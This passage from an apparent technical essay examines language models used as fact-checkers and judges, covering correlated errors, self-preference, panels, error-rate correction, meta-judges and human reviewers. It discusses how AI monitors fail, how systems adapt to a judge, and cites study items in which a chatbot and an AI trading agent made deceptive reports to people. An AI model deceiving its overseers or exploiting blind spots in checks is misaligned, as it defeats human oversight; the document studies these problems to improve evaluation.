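where $\varphi$ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses 20%, independence leaves only 4% of the errors uncaught. With a correlation of 0.6, the second term adds $0.6 \times 0.16$, or 9.6 points, so 13.6% remain. The second checker then catches about a third of what the first one missed, when an independent one would have caught four fifths.

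The formula also applies to a writer and its checker. Suppose each would answer 10% of questions wrongly, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Both would then be wrong on 6.4% of the questions, so the checker would be wrong on 64% of the questions the writer got wrong. It may still notice a problem if its wrong answer differs from the writer's.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

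*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, and 349 models and 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Averaged across pairs of models, the rate was 60% on Helm, where random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

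Models can be expected to share more wrong answers than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are tempting to any reader. But a few pairs agreed so often that tempting options can't be the whole explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using one of these models to check the other would have given a user almost no independent second opinion.

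Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), the judges read the answers themselves. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. To compare each judge with each writer, the researchers used a measure of similarity with the same form as Cohen's kappa:

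$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

The measure corrects for chance because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are independent. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

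Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. After the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged, similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. They caution that this doesn't establish a cause, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

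### Whether better models err more alike

On average, more accurate models seem to share more of their mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy had a smaller effect, about 5 points, and a shared company added 6.6. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared only models from different developers within each group, and also found that similarity rose with accuracy.

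The best recent evidence comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The three models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five much smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.20.

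Some of the 0.56 correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which matter more as models improve. If the key were wrong on 4% of the pairs, models marked wrong on 8% would show a correlation of about 0.43 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues reversed some labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they report that test for the weaker judges, whose many real errors would mask the effect of a few bad labels.

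A high correlation also doesn't make strong models a worse pair, because they make far fewer errors. At these rates, two of the leading models would both be wrong on about 5% of the items, and two of the small ones on about 16%, even though the leading models share a larger fraction of their errors.

The correlation between a given pair of models varies widely from task to task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while the other leading models it compared averaged 0.90 with one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts on 568 questions, the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74. The model versions and measures differ, so these results don't necessarily conflict, but one test is not enough to safely call any two models independent.

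### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers over equally good answers from other models. The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer, but a strong model's answer may be the better one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a separate assessment of the answer's quality from the score the judge gives it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with verifiable answers and counts how often a judge prefers its own answer when the other model's is better. In one of its tests, the average rate ranged from 40% to 68%, depending on the judge.

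Even that can mislead. A judge that got a question wrong may not recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured

$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

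with the same competing answer in both cases. Across 16 models and 9 datasets, the swap accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On a set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, but only 0.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Some of the effect was real, especially in larger Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time on the same questions, 19.3 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

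Authorship explains little of the problem, but the judge still approves the wrong answer, and would often do so if a different model had written it. Giving the judge text from another model therefore won't help a search and revision loop much, because the judge still has to be able to produce the correct answer itself or find it.

A judge can also favor models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight families chose between answers from every pair of families, but no judge saw answers it had written itself. The paper measured bias by comparing how much support the same answers got from their own family's judge and from the other judges. Qwen answers won 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi answers won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so the bias was 7.6 points in both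 cases. Across the four families, it ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers mixes bias with answer quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so that comparison gives a gap of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi.

Familiar wording seems to explain much of the family effect. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each fragment of text from their own family as to text from other families, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The order of the answers was a bigger problem than family, though. Swapping the order changed the judge's chosen winner in 55.4% of cases.

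In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favored their own answers slightly less when the writers' names were revealed. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. A model can apparently favor its own text without being told who wrote it, so hiding the writer's name may not be enough to prevent self-preference. Most of these experiments asked judges to compare whole answers, however, so the size of the effect may be different for a checker that judges a single claim.

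### A different model family

Asking the same model again adds very little information. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so thirty answers from one model carried about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. A consistent verdict can also be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that two commercially deployed judges were highly repeatable but strongly influenced by the order of the answers.

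Using a different model helps more, with a correlation of 0.59 in the same estimation test. Whether that model comes from another family matters much less. The next table compares correlations within and between families in four studies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task much like the verdict step in a fact-checking loop. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers product labeling for online shops, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) covers groups of agents that vote on decisions.

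| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Only the product labels show a large benefit from changing model families. In the study of voting agents, models from different families looked more alike than models from the same family, but the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for ability and subject. Changing families is still a sensible default because it should reduce the bias towards familiar text and rarely has much downside, but it doesn't make the second model independent.

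### Panels of models

A panel asks several models and takes the majority verdict. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\varphi$, the panel contains about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

independent judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sentence pairs that 100 people had labeled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models couldn't exceed 2.6.

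The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, but Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Asking the models to reason before they answered made their errors more alike. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best model requires testing them all on known answers, and a panel gives some protection against choosing a bad one.

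Other panels have done better. *SynthAVE* used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed each combination on its own.

Mixing strong and weak models makes the errors of a panel's judges more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading and small models correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three. Judges need to be accurate as well as independent, since a coin toss is independent of every model but catches errors only by luck.

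Hossain and colleagues tested, on eight collections of factual claims, two rules that give less weight to models that tend to err together. Neither rule beat a plain majority vote overall.

### Debate, separate evidence and checks without a model

In a debate, two models argue over a claim and a third model or a person decides. If both debaters share a false belief, neither has a reason to challenge it. Assigning one debater to argue that the claim is false could help, because that debater has to search for objections it wouldn't otherwise raise. It would also have to object to true claims, which are the majority in most texts, so the judge needs to be good at rejecting weak arguments. Goel and colleagues list debate among the settings where the effect of similarity between models still needs study.

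The case for giving checkers separate evidence is clearer. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and half of those misses happen because a wrong page supports the claim. If both checkers read the same page, they share all the misses it causes. Even if their other misses are independent, about 11% of errors get past both checkers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. If each checker finds its own page, and the pages are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. Two checkers should therefore run separate searches, preferably in different kinds of sources.

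These figures are illustrative, and there is little direct evidence on how much separate searches reduce the correlation in practice. Kohli's judges worked only from the sentences they were given, so the correlations in that study exclude the effect of shared web pages. Shared pages could raise the correlation, but they could also lower it if an accurate page corrects a false belief that both models learned in training.

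Checks that don't use a language model fail for different reasons than models do, which makes them useful alongside a model. A program can add up a column, run code, confirm that a quotation appears in its source or look up a date in a database. Nearly every number that both Claude and the strict tracing rules accepted was traceable. But such checks cover only a small part of most texts. People also make different errors than models do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), human and model errors correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

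### What a partly dependent checker is worth

If 100 of a text's 1,000 claims are wrong, a checker that misses 20% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the right claims will catch 80 errors and raise 90 false alarms. Suppose a second checker has the same rates, its mistakes of both kinds have a correlation of 0.6 with the first checker's, and every claim that either checker rejects is flagged. Together they catch about 86 errors and raise about 122 false alarms. The second checker therefore catches about six more errors but adds about 32 false alarms for somebody to review, or about five for each extra error.

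An independent second checker would have caught 16 more errors but raised 81 more false alarms, again about five for each error. With equal rates, correlation reduces the extra errors caught and the extra false alarms in the same proportion. A partly dependent checker therefore offers the same trade-off on a smaller scale, but it takes just as much compute to run. Whether catching six more errors is worth it depends on the text, though for a medical leaflet it probably is.

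If an automatic reviser acts on the flags, it may be better to change only the claims that both checkers reject. In this example, that rule catches about 74 errors, six fewer than one checker alone, but cuts the false alarms from 90 to 58. With independent checkers, it would cut them to 9 but catch only 64 errors.

The main risk is that people may overestimate how much a second checker helps. With one checker, about 2.4% of the claims that pass are wrong. A second checker lowers the share to 1.7%, but somebody who assumed that the checkers were independent would expect 0.5% and might skip a further check that the text still needed. Measuring the correlation between the checkers' errors requires a test on items with known answers. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number of judges settled after about 200 items.

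## Testing the checker against known answers

To find out how many errors get through, somebody has to compare the checker's verdicts with something other than a model's opinion. Adding a second checker, or a panel of them, doesn't show this. Asking another model to grade the checker doesn't either, because that model also misses errors, as does any model that grades it in turn. Laban and colleagues could tell that GPT-5.4 judged document damage poorly only because ordinary programs had measured the damage separately.

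### What can end the regress

The most direct test compares the checker's verdicts with a labeled sample. A person draws claims from the kind of text the checker will handle and uses the sources to determine whether each one is right. They do this before looking at the verdicts, because they might otherwise go along with a confident one.

The labels can be wrong too. If the answer key marks four wrong claims as right and the checker flags them, they count as four false alarms. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow several valid readings, while the usual test reduces the human ratings to one label per item. In RARR's demonstration, a strict reader would reject the corrected sentence about sleep and a lenient one would accept it. Such items belong in a separate group because a checker's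 disagreement with the key on them is weak evidence about its accuracy.

Seeded errors are an easier source of known answers. Someone takes claims that have passed a careful check, changes one detail in some of them, such as a date or a unit, and mixes them with the rest. The unchanged claims are needed to measure the false alarm rate. Seeding also gives a quick estimate of how many real errors the checker missed. If it catches 40 of 50 planted errors and 24 real ones, and its catch rate is the same for both, the text had about 30 real errors, and the checker missed about six.

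That estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but they may be much easier. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' strict rules certified 1.3% of deliberately altered values but 13% of the untraceable numbers that AI agents had produced. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the gap makes sense because most of the agents' wrong numbers matched something in the result files, and altered values usually don't. Good planted errors therefore resemble the ones the writer actually makes, such as a lost qualifier or a figure for the wrong year.

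Later events can also show whether the checker was right. A forecast comes true or doesn't, a program crashes, or a court clerk can't find a case that a lawyer cited. Nobody has to label these outcomes by hand, but they arrive late and cover only some claims. Nobody may ever notice a wrong birth date in a biography, so counting only the errors people report would make the checker look better than it is. Outcomes work best as a test when every claim eventually has one, as forecasts do.

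### Measuring misses and false alarms

Suppose a team tests a checker on 100 wrong claims and 100 right ones, and it passes 30 of the wrong ones and flags 5 of the right ones. The estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 40%, and the estimated false alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. Smaller tests can be badly misleading. For example, a checker that misses 14% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching every error in a set of 20.

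Collecting 100 wrong claims takes the most work. If one claim in 50 is wrong, a random sample needs about 5,000 labels to include that many. Somebody has to label passed claims as well as flagged ones, because the flagged claims contain only errors that the checker caught. In the earlier base-rate example, only two of the 933 passed claims were wrong, so even a patient reader might find neither. This difficulty is the best argument for seeding, which can supply 100 wrong claims in an afternoon.

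### Correcting a reported error rate

Once the team knows both rates, it can correct the checker's count. With $w$, $m$ and $f$ again for the share of wrong claims, the miss rate and the false alarm rate, the share of claims the checker flags is

$$F = (1-m)\,w + f\,(1-w)$$

The first term is the errors it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{F - f}{1 - m - f}$$

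or, in words, the flag rate minus the false alarm rate, divided by one minus both error rates. If the checker flags 10% of the claims, with 5% false alarms and 30% misses, the true error rate is $0.05/0.65$, or 7.7%. In a text of 1,000 claims, that means 77 wrong ones. The checker catches 54 of them and also flags 46 right claims, which together make up the 100 flags, and it misses the other 23.

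Here the raw figure of 10% is too high because false alarms outnumber misses. In a worse text, the raw figure would be too low. If 30% of the claims were wrong, the same checker would flag only 24.5%. The checker also makes improvements look smaller than they are, because it multiplies every difference in error rate by 0.65. If a writer cuts its error rate from 30% to 20%, the flag rate falls by only 6.5 points.

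The formula gives a negative result if the checker flags a smaller share of claims than its false alarm rate, which can happen by chance or because one of the rates was estimated wrongly. If the two error rates add up to one, the checker flags right and wrong claims equally often, so its count contains no information about how many claims are wrong. The formula also corrects only the total and can't show which 54 of the 100 flags are correct.

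### How certain the corrected rate is

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, and they presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their main practical addition is a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the labeled sample. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

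$$\frac{\dfrac{F(1-F)}{n} + w^2\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_w} + (1-w)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_r}}{(1-m-f)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of claims the checker judged, and $n_w$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of wrong and right claims in the labeled sample. The interval also includes small adjustments for limited samples.

In the example, with 1,000 claims and labels for 100 right claims and 100 wrong ones, the 95% interval around 7.7% runs from 0% to about 14%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, because most claims are right. If the false alarm rate were really 10%, false alarms alone could account for every flag. Running the checker on more text hardly narrows the interval. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot sample, then allocating the remaining labels where they narrow the interval most. Here that means labeling about 157 right claims and 43 wrong ones,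 which gives an interval of roughly 1% to 13%.

But people could also label 200 randomly sampled claims from the text directly, without a checker. If 7.7% of those claims turned out to be wrong, the interval would be much narrower, from about 5% to 12%. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None of the seven judges they tested, when combined with a labeled sample, gave a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

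Text with few errors makes this harder. If a checker is equally accurate on right and wrong claims, the condition Lee and colleagues derive requires it to be at least 85% accurate even when half the claims are wrong, and more than 98% accurate when only 2% are wrong. Every system in the LLM-AggreFact table scores far below 98%. So a team that only wants to know how many errors its reports contain is probably better off reading a random sample. A checker is still useful because it flags particular claims and one labeled set can serve for many texts.

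The intervals seem sound. In simulations with a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, they contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did. In 95% to 99% of trials in the Chatbot Arena test, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, they contained the rate at which people preferred a model's answers. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

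### When the labeled sample differs from the text

A labeled sample often contains a much higher share of errors than the text in use, especially if someone planted errors in it. The correction still works in that case because it depends only on how often the checker flags wrong claims and how often it flags right ones, but other methods can fail. In the balanced sample above, 93% of the flagged claims and 24% of the passed claims were wrong. Applying those shares to the text with 10% flagged gives an error rate of about 31%, four times the true rate. Another common method adds the average gap between labels and verdicts to the raw score, which gives 22.5%. Both methods are reasonable if the labeled sample is a random draw from the text, and they can then be more precise than the correction. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that both give wrong estimates when the share of wrong items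 differs between the sample and the text.

Every method here becomes unreliable if the checker's error rates change unnoticed. Suppose the writer's style improves, its remaining errors become more plausible, and the checker's miss rate rises from 30% to 50%. If 7.7% of claims are still wrong, the flag rate falls to 8.5%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimate of 5.3%, so the text appears more accurate only because its errors are harder to catch. Planted errors that are easier to catch than real ones also make the estimate too low. If the checker misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of real ones, the corrected rate in the example is 5.9% instead of 7.7%.

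Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the rates separately for groups that the checker may treat differently, such as short and long answers. For a search and revision loop, sensible groups would be claims with and without numbers, or well-known and obscure subjects. Each group needs its own labeled examples, so a small team can label enough for only a few groups.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

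Developers often validate a checker by reporting how often it agrees with people. In the example above, the checker agrees with the correct labels on 93.1% of the claims, but a program that passes every claim would agree on 92.3%.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 for that program and 0.57 for the checker. Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments from March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons based on expert preferences; JudgeBench, with 350 items that have objectively correct answers; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The table shows results for six of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

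| Judge | MT-Bench agreement (%) | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement (%) | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 0.51 | 96.4 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 0.49 | 95.6 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 0.47 | 66.4 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 0.46 | 81.2 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 0.45 | 66.7 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0 | 0.41 | 64.5 | 0.29 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, and at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the 0.48 they report.

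Agreement scores for these six judges differ by at most four points on MT-Bench but by up to 32 on JudgeBench. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4, released two years after GPT-4o, scores barely higher on MT-Bench but has twice the kappa on JudgeBench. Someone who chooses a fact-checker by its agreement with people's preferences could easily pick one that can't recognize a wrong answer.

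Repeatability is no better a guide. Qwen 3 8B, the more extreme of the two repeatable but order-sensitive judges mentioned earlier, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, yet chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the order, repeating each test at least three times and using at least two benchmarks, one of them with objectively correct answers. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning to make the comparison fair, so some judges may do better in normal use.

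### Comparing systems of similar strength

A judge that separates good systems from bad ones may still be unable to tell which of two good systems is better. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested this with automatic benchmarks that rank language models, mostly by having a judge model compare their answers. Developers usually validate these benchmarks by showing that the ranking resembles the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Xu and colleagues repeated that test using only pairs of models with similar scores.

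Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one reverses the other. For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, tau between the judge's ranking and people's was 0.869 over all pairs but 0.196 for pairs less than two points apart, which is roughly the improvement that recent papers report on this benchmark. Ignoring ties, the judge ordered about 93% of all pairs as people did, but only about 60% of the close ones, where chance would give 50%. At the margins typical for six other benchmarks, tau ranged from −0.14 to 0.38.

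Some of this drop is unavoidable. Close pairs are harder for any measure, the human ranking has errors of its own, and a few of the results rest on small numbers of pairs. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger judge might separate them better. But none of this makes a two-point gain more meaningful. Comparing each answer with those of several models helped on WildBench, where tau for close pairs was 0.455 with three reference models and zero or below with any one of them alone. But on AlpacaEval, spreading the same number of comparisons over several reference models did not consistently help.

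Successive versions in a revision loop share most of their sentences, so a checker validated on clearly good and clearly bad reports may be of little use for deciding whether the third version improves on the second. The labeled sample for that task should contain pairs of successive versions, with the better one known.

### Overall scores and the criteria behind them

Judges often score several criteria and then give an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether the verdict follows from those scores. They had four models compare answers to the 500 difficult user requests in the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark, scoring correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving a verdict. Then they fitted statistical models to predict each verdict from the judge's five scores.

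The criterion scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When DeepSeek judged without writing out its reasoning, the unexplained share was 87% to 91%. The criteria also ranked the systems almost identically, with most correlations above 0.93, so scoring five criteria added little information. After the benchmark converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess, the criteria explained almost all of the variation that remained, and the rankings looked very stable.

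Feuer and colleagues are partly right to conclude that the ratings hide the uncertainty. Averaging over hundreds of requests should remove random variation, so a sound benchmark would also produce a smooth ranking, but averaging can't remove a judge's consistent preference for something outside the criteria. Unexplained variation also isn't necessarily error, because a judge may be responding to a real fault that the criteria leave out. The study covers one benchmark and four older judges, so the percentages won't apply to current checkers, but the test is easy to copy. A checker that rates dates, names and sources separately and then passes a claim despite a failed date has a fault that an overall accuracy score could hide.

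### Systems that adapt to the judge

A checker may lose its validity even if nobody changes it. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026) that this can happen to models that grade search systems. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the same kind of judge into new systems to rank search results or select training data. The systems do improve, as tests with human assessors cited by Dietz confirm. But the new systems now produce outputs that the judge scores highly, and the old human labels can't show whether it grades those outputs accurately, because they cover only systems built without the judge. People may eventually adopt worse systems because they score higher.

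Dietz gives no new data, but the correction formula offers a way to test the argument. Take a text with 100 wrong claims out of 1,000, and the checker with 30% misses and 5% false alarms. A reviser repairs the 70 errors that the checker catches and harms nothing else, so 3% of the claims are still wrong. Somebody then measures the revised text and corrects the count with the old rates. The result depends on who does the measuring:

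| Checker used for the final measurement | Estimated error rate (%) | True error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same one, missing the same 30 errors again | 0 | 3 |
| A different one, with misses correlated at 0.6 | 1.1 | 3 |
| A different one, with independent misses | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the checker misses 100% of the remaining errors, yet rerunning it on the old labeled sample would still give a miss rate of 30%. Dietz's claim about old labels therefore holds whenever the misses repeat, as they often do with the same model. Using another model for the final measurement helps, but leading models' errors are correlated enough that it would find only some of the remaining errors.

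Dietz's further claim, that worse systems may win, also holds in this example. If a rival text never went through the loop and had 2% errors, the judge would estimate its error rate correctly but rank it below the revised text, which has 3% errors and appears to have none. The loop did cut errors from 10% to 3%, but the judge overstated the improvement.

Dietz proposes that people judge current systems afresh in every round of evaluation, using material that a model couldn't have guessed. For a search and revision loop, people would label a random sample of the revised text, including claims that passed the check. Dietz also argues that developers can't build human judgment into a system the way they can build in a model. This is true of a particular person's reading of a new text, but developers train models on human ratings, so systems can also adapt to what raters tend to like.

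### Models that judge judges

Some researchers have a model review another model's verdict along with the reasons for it. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey this work in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* and consider it promising. In one system, several models score each judgment and discard those below a threshold. This filter raised precision on JudgeBench by more than 15%. Because JudgeBench has known answers, the result is good evidence that the filter removes bad judgments, although the filter also leaves some items without a verdict.

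Other results are weaker. A training method called Meta-Rewarding, in which one model answers, judges its answers and then judges those judgments, raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. But AlpacaEval uses a language model to pick the winners, so the result still depends on a language model's judgment. Researchers who measured bias directly found meta-judges about as biased as single judges, though answer order affected them modestly less. Silva and colleagues themselves list shared biases among the unsolved problems.

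A meta-judge, a second model that reviews the checker's judgments, can filter out false alarms. In the earlier example, 54 of the 100 flags were correct. If the meta-judge upheld 90% of the correct flags and 40% of the false alarms (both figures are invented), 67 flags would remain, and about 73% of them would be correct. This would spare the reviser many needless edits. But the meta-judge would also dismiss about five correct flags, and if it reviewed only flags, it would not catch the 23 errors the checker had missed.

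A user would need to know the true values of the invented figures, and a third model can't supply them. But the checker and its meta-judge together produce one final verdict per claim, so one sample of labeled claims can test them as a single system. Comparing the misses and false alarms on that sample with and without the meta-judge also shows whether it is worth using.

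## People as the last check

The usual safeguard against a faulty check is a person who reads and approves the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight and that chatbot companies tell users to check important answers. But a person improves the result only by catching errors the models missed. Reviewers also often know the machine's verdict before forming their own, which can change their judgment.

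### Where people and models differ

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items from eight collections. For some items, raters judged whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Other items tested factual or cultural knowledge. Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common answer of the three counted as the human verdict.

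Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but often not on the same ones.

| | Claude right (% of items) | Claude wrong (% of items) |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8 | 12.7 |
| People wrong | 15.5 | 22.0 |

Someone who always knew whether to believe Claude or the people in the study would be right on 78.0% of the items. Gemini 3 Flash, the other model in the study, was less useful to Claude than people were. People corrected more of Claude's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight collections, although their overall accuracy was slightly lower than Gemini's.

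In some collections, most disagreements between people and Claude go in one direction. Among clearly specified household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Claude accepted, while Claude refused only two that people accepted. Among reports from an AI trading agent to its manager, people cleared 31 honest reports that Claude had called deceptive, and called two honest reports deceptive that Claude had cleared. But Claude caught four deceptive reports that people missed.

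To benefit from these differences, someone has to decide whether to believe the human or the model. Exactly one of them was right on 28.2% of the items. Combining their answers beats Claude alone only if whoever settles those cases chooses correctly more than 55% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried to automate the choice, mostly with rules based on how confident the human and the model each were. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better of the two alone.

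Confidence is a poor guide to which items people should check, because models are often confident when they are wrong. If a system sends people only the items the model is unsure about, people never see the model's confident errors. On the collections about deception and unsafe actions, about 59% of the corrections that people could have made were missed by all three routing methods the researchers compared.

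### What a model's suggestion does to the reviewer

In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three likely answers from Claude, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Claude's confidence in them, so that raters could not tell which one it rated most likely. In the other, Gemini split the question into steps and filled in those it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater.

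| Assistance | All items, alone → assisted (%) | Items the model got wrong (%) | Items the model got right (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's suggested answers | 62.5 → 61.7 | 36.7 → 20.6 | +7.3 |
| Gemini's partly completed steps | 62.5 → 64.5 | 36.2 → 21.8 | +11.5 |

People were about as accurate overall with Claude's suggestions as without them, but they were much less useful as a check on Claude. Of the roughly 1,370 items Claude got wrong, people working alone answered about 500 correctly, and people with Claude's suggestions about 280. They made up for most of this loss on items Claude got right, where a reviewer adds nothing by agreeing.

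Claude's list of suggestions often included the right answer. In the deception collection, when Claude's top suggestion was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one of those items, a chatbot's answer about eating disorders assumed that the user was male, and the chatbot then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this deceptive, each in less than a minute. Claude's list included that reading, but its top suggestion was that the statement was truthful. Two of the three people who saw the list agreed with the top suggestion, one with complete confidence.

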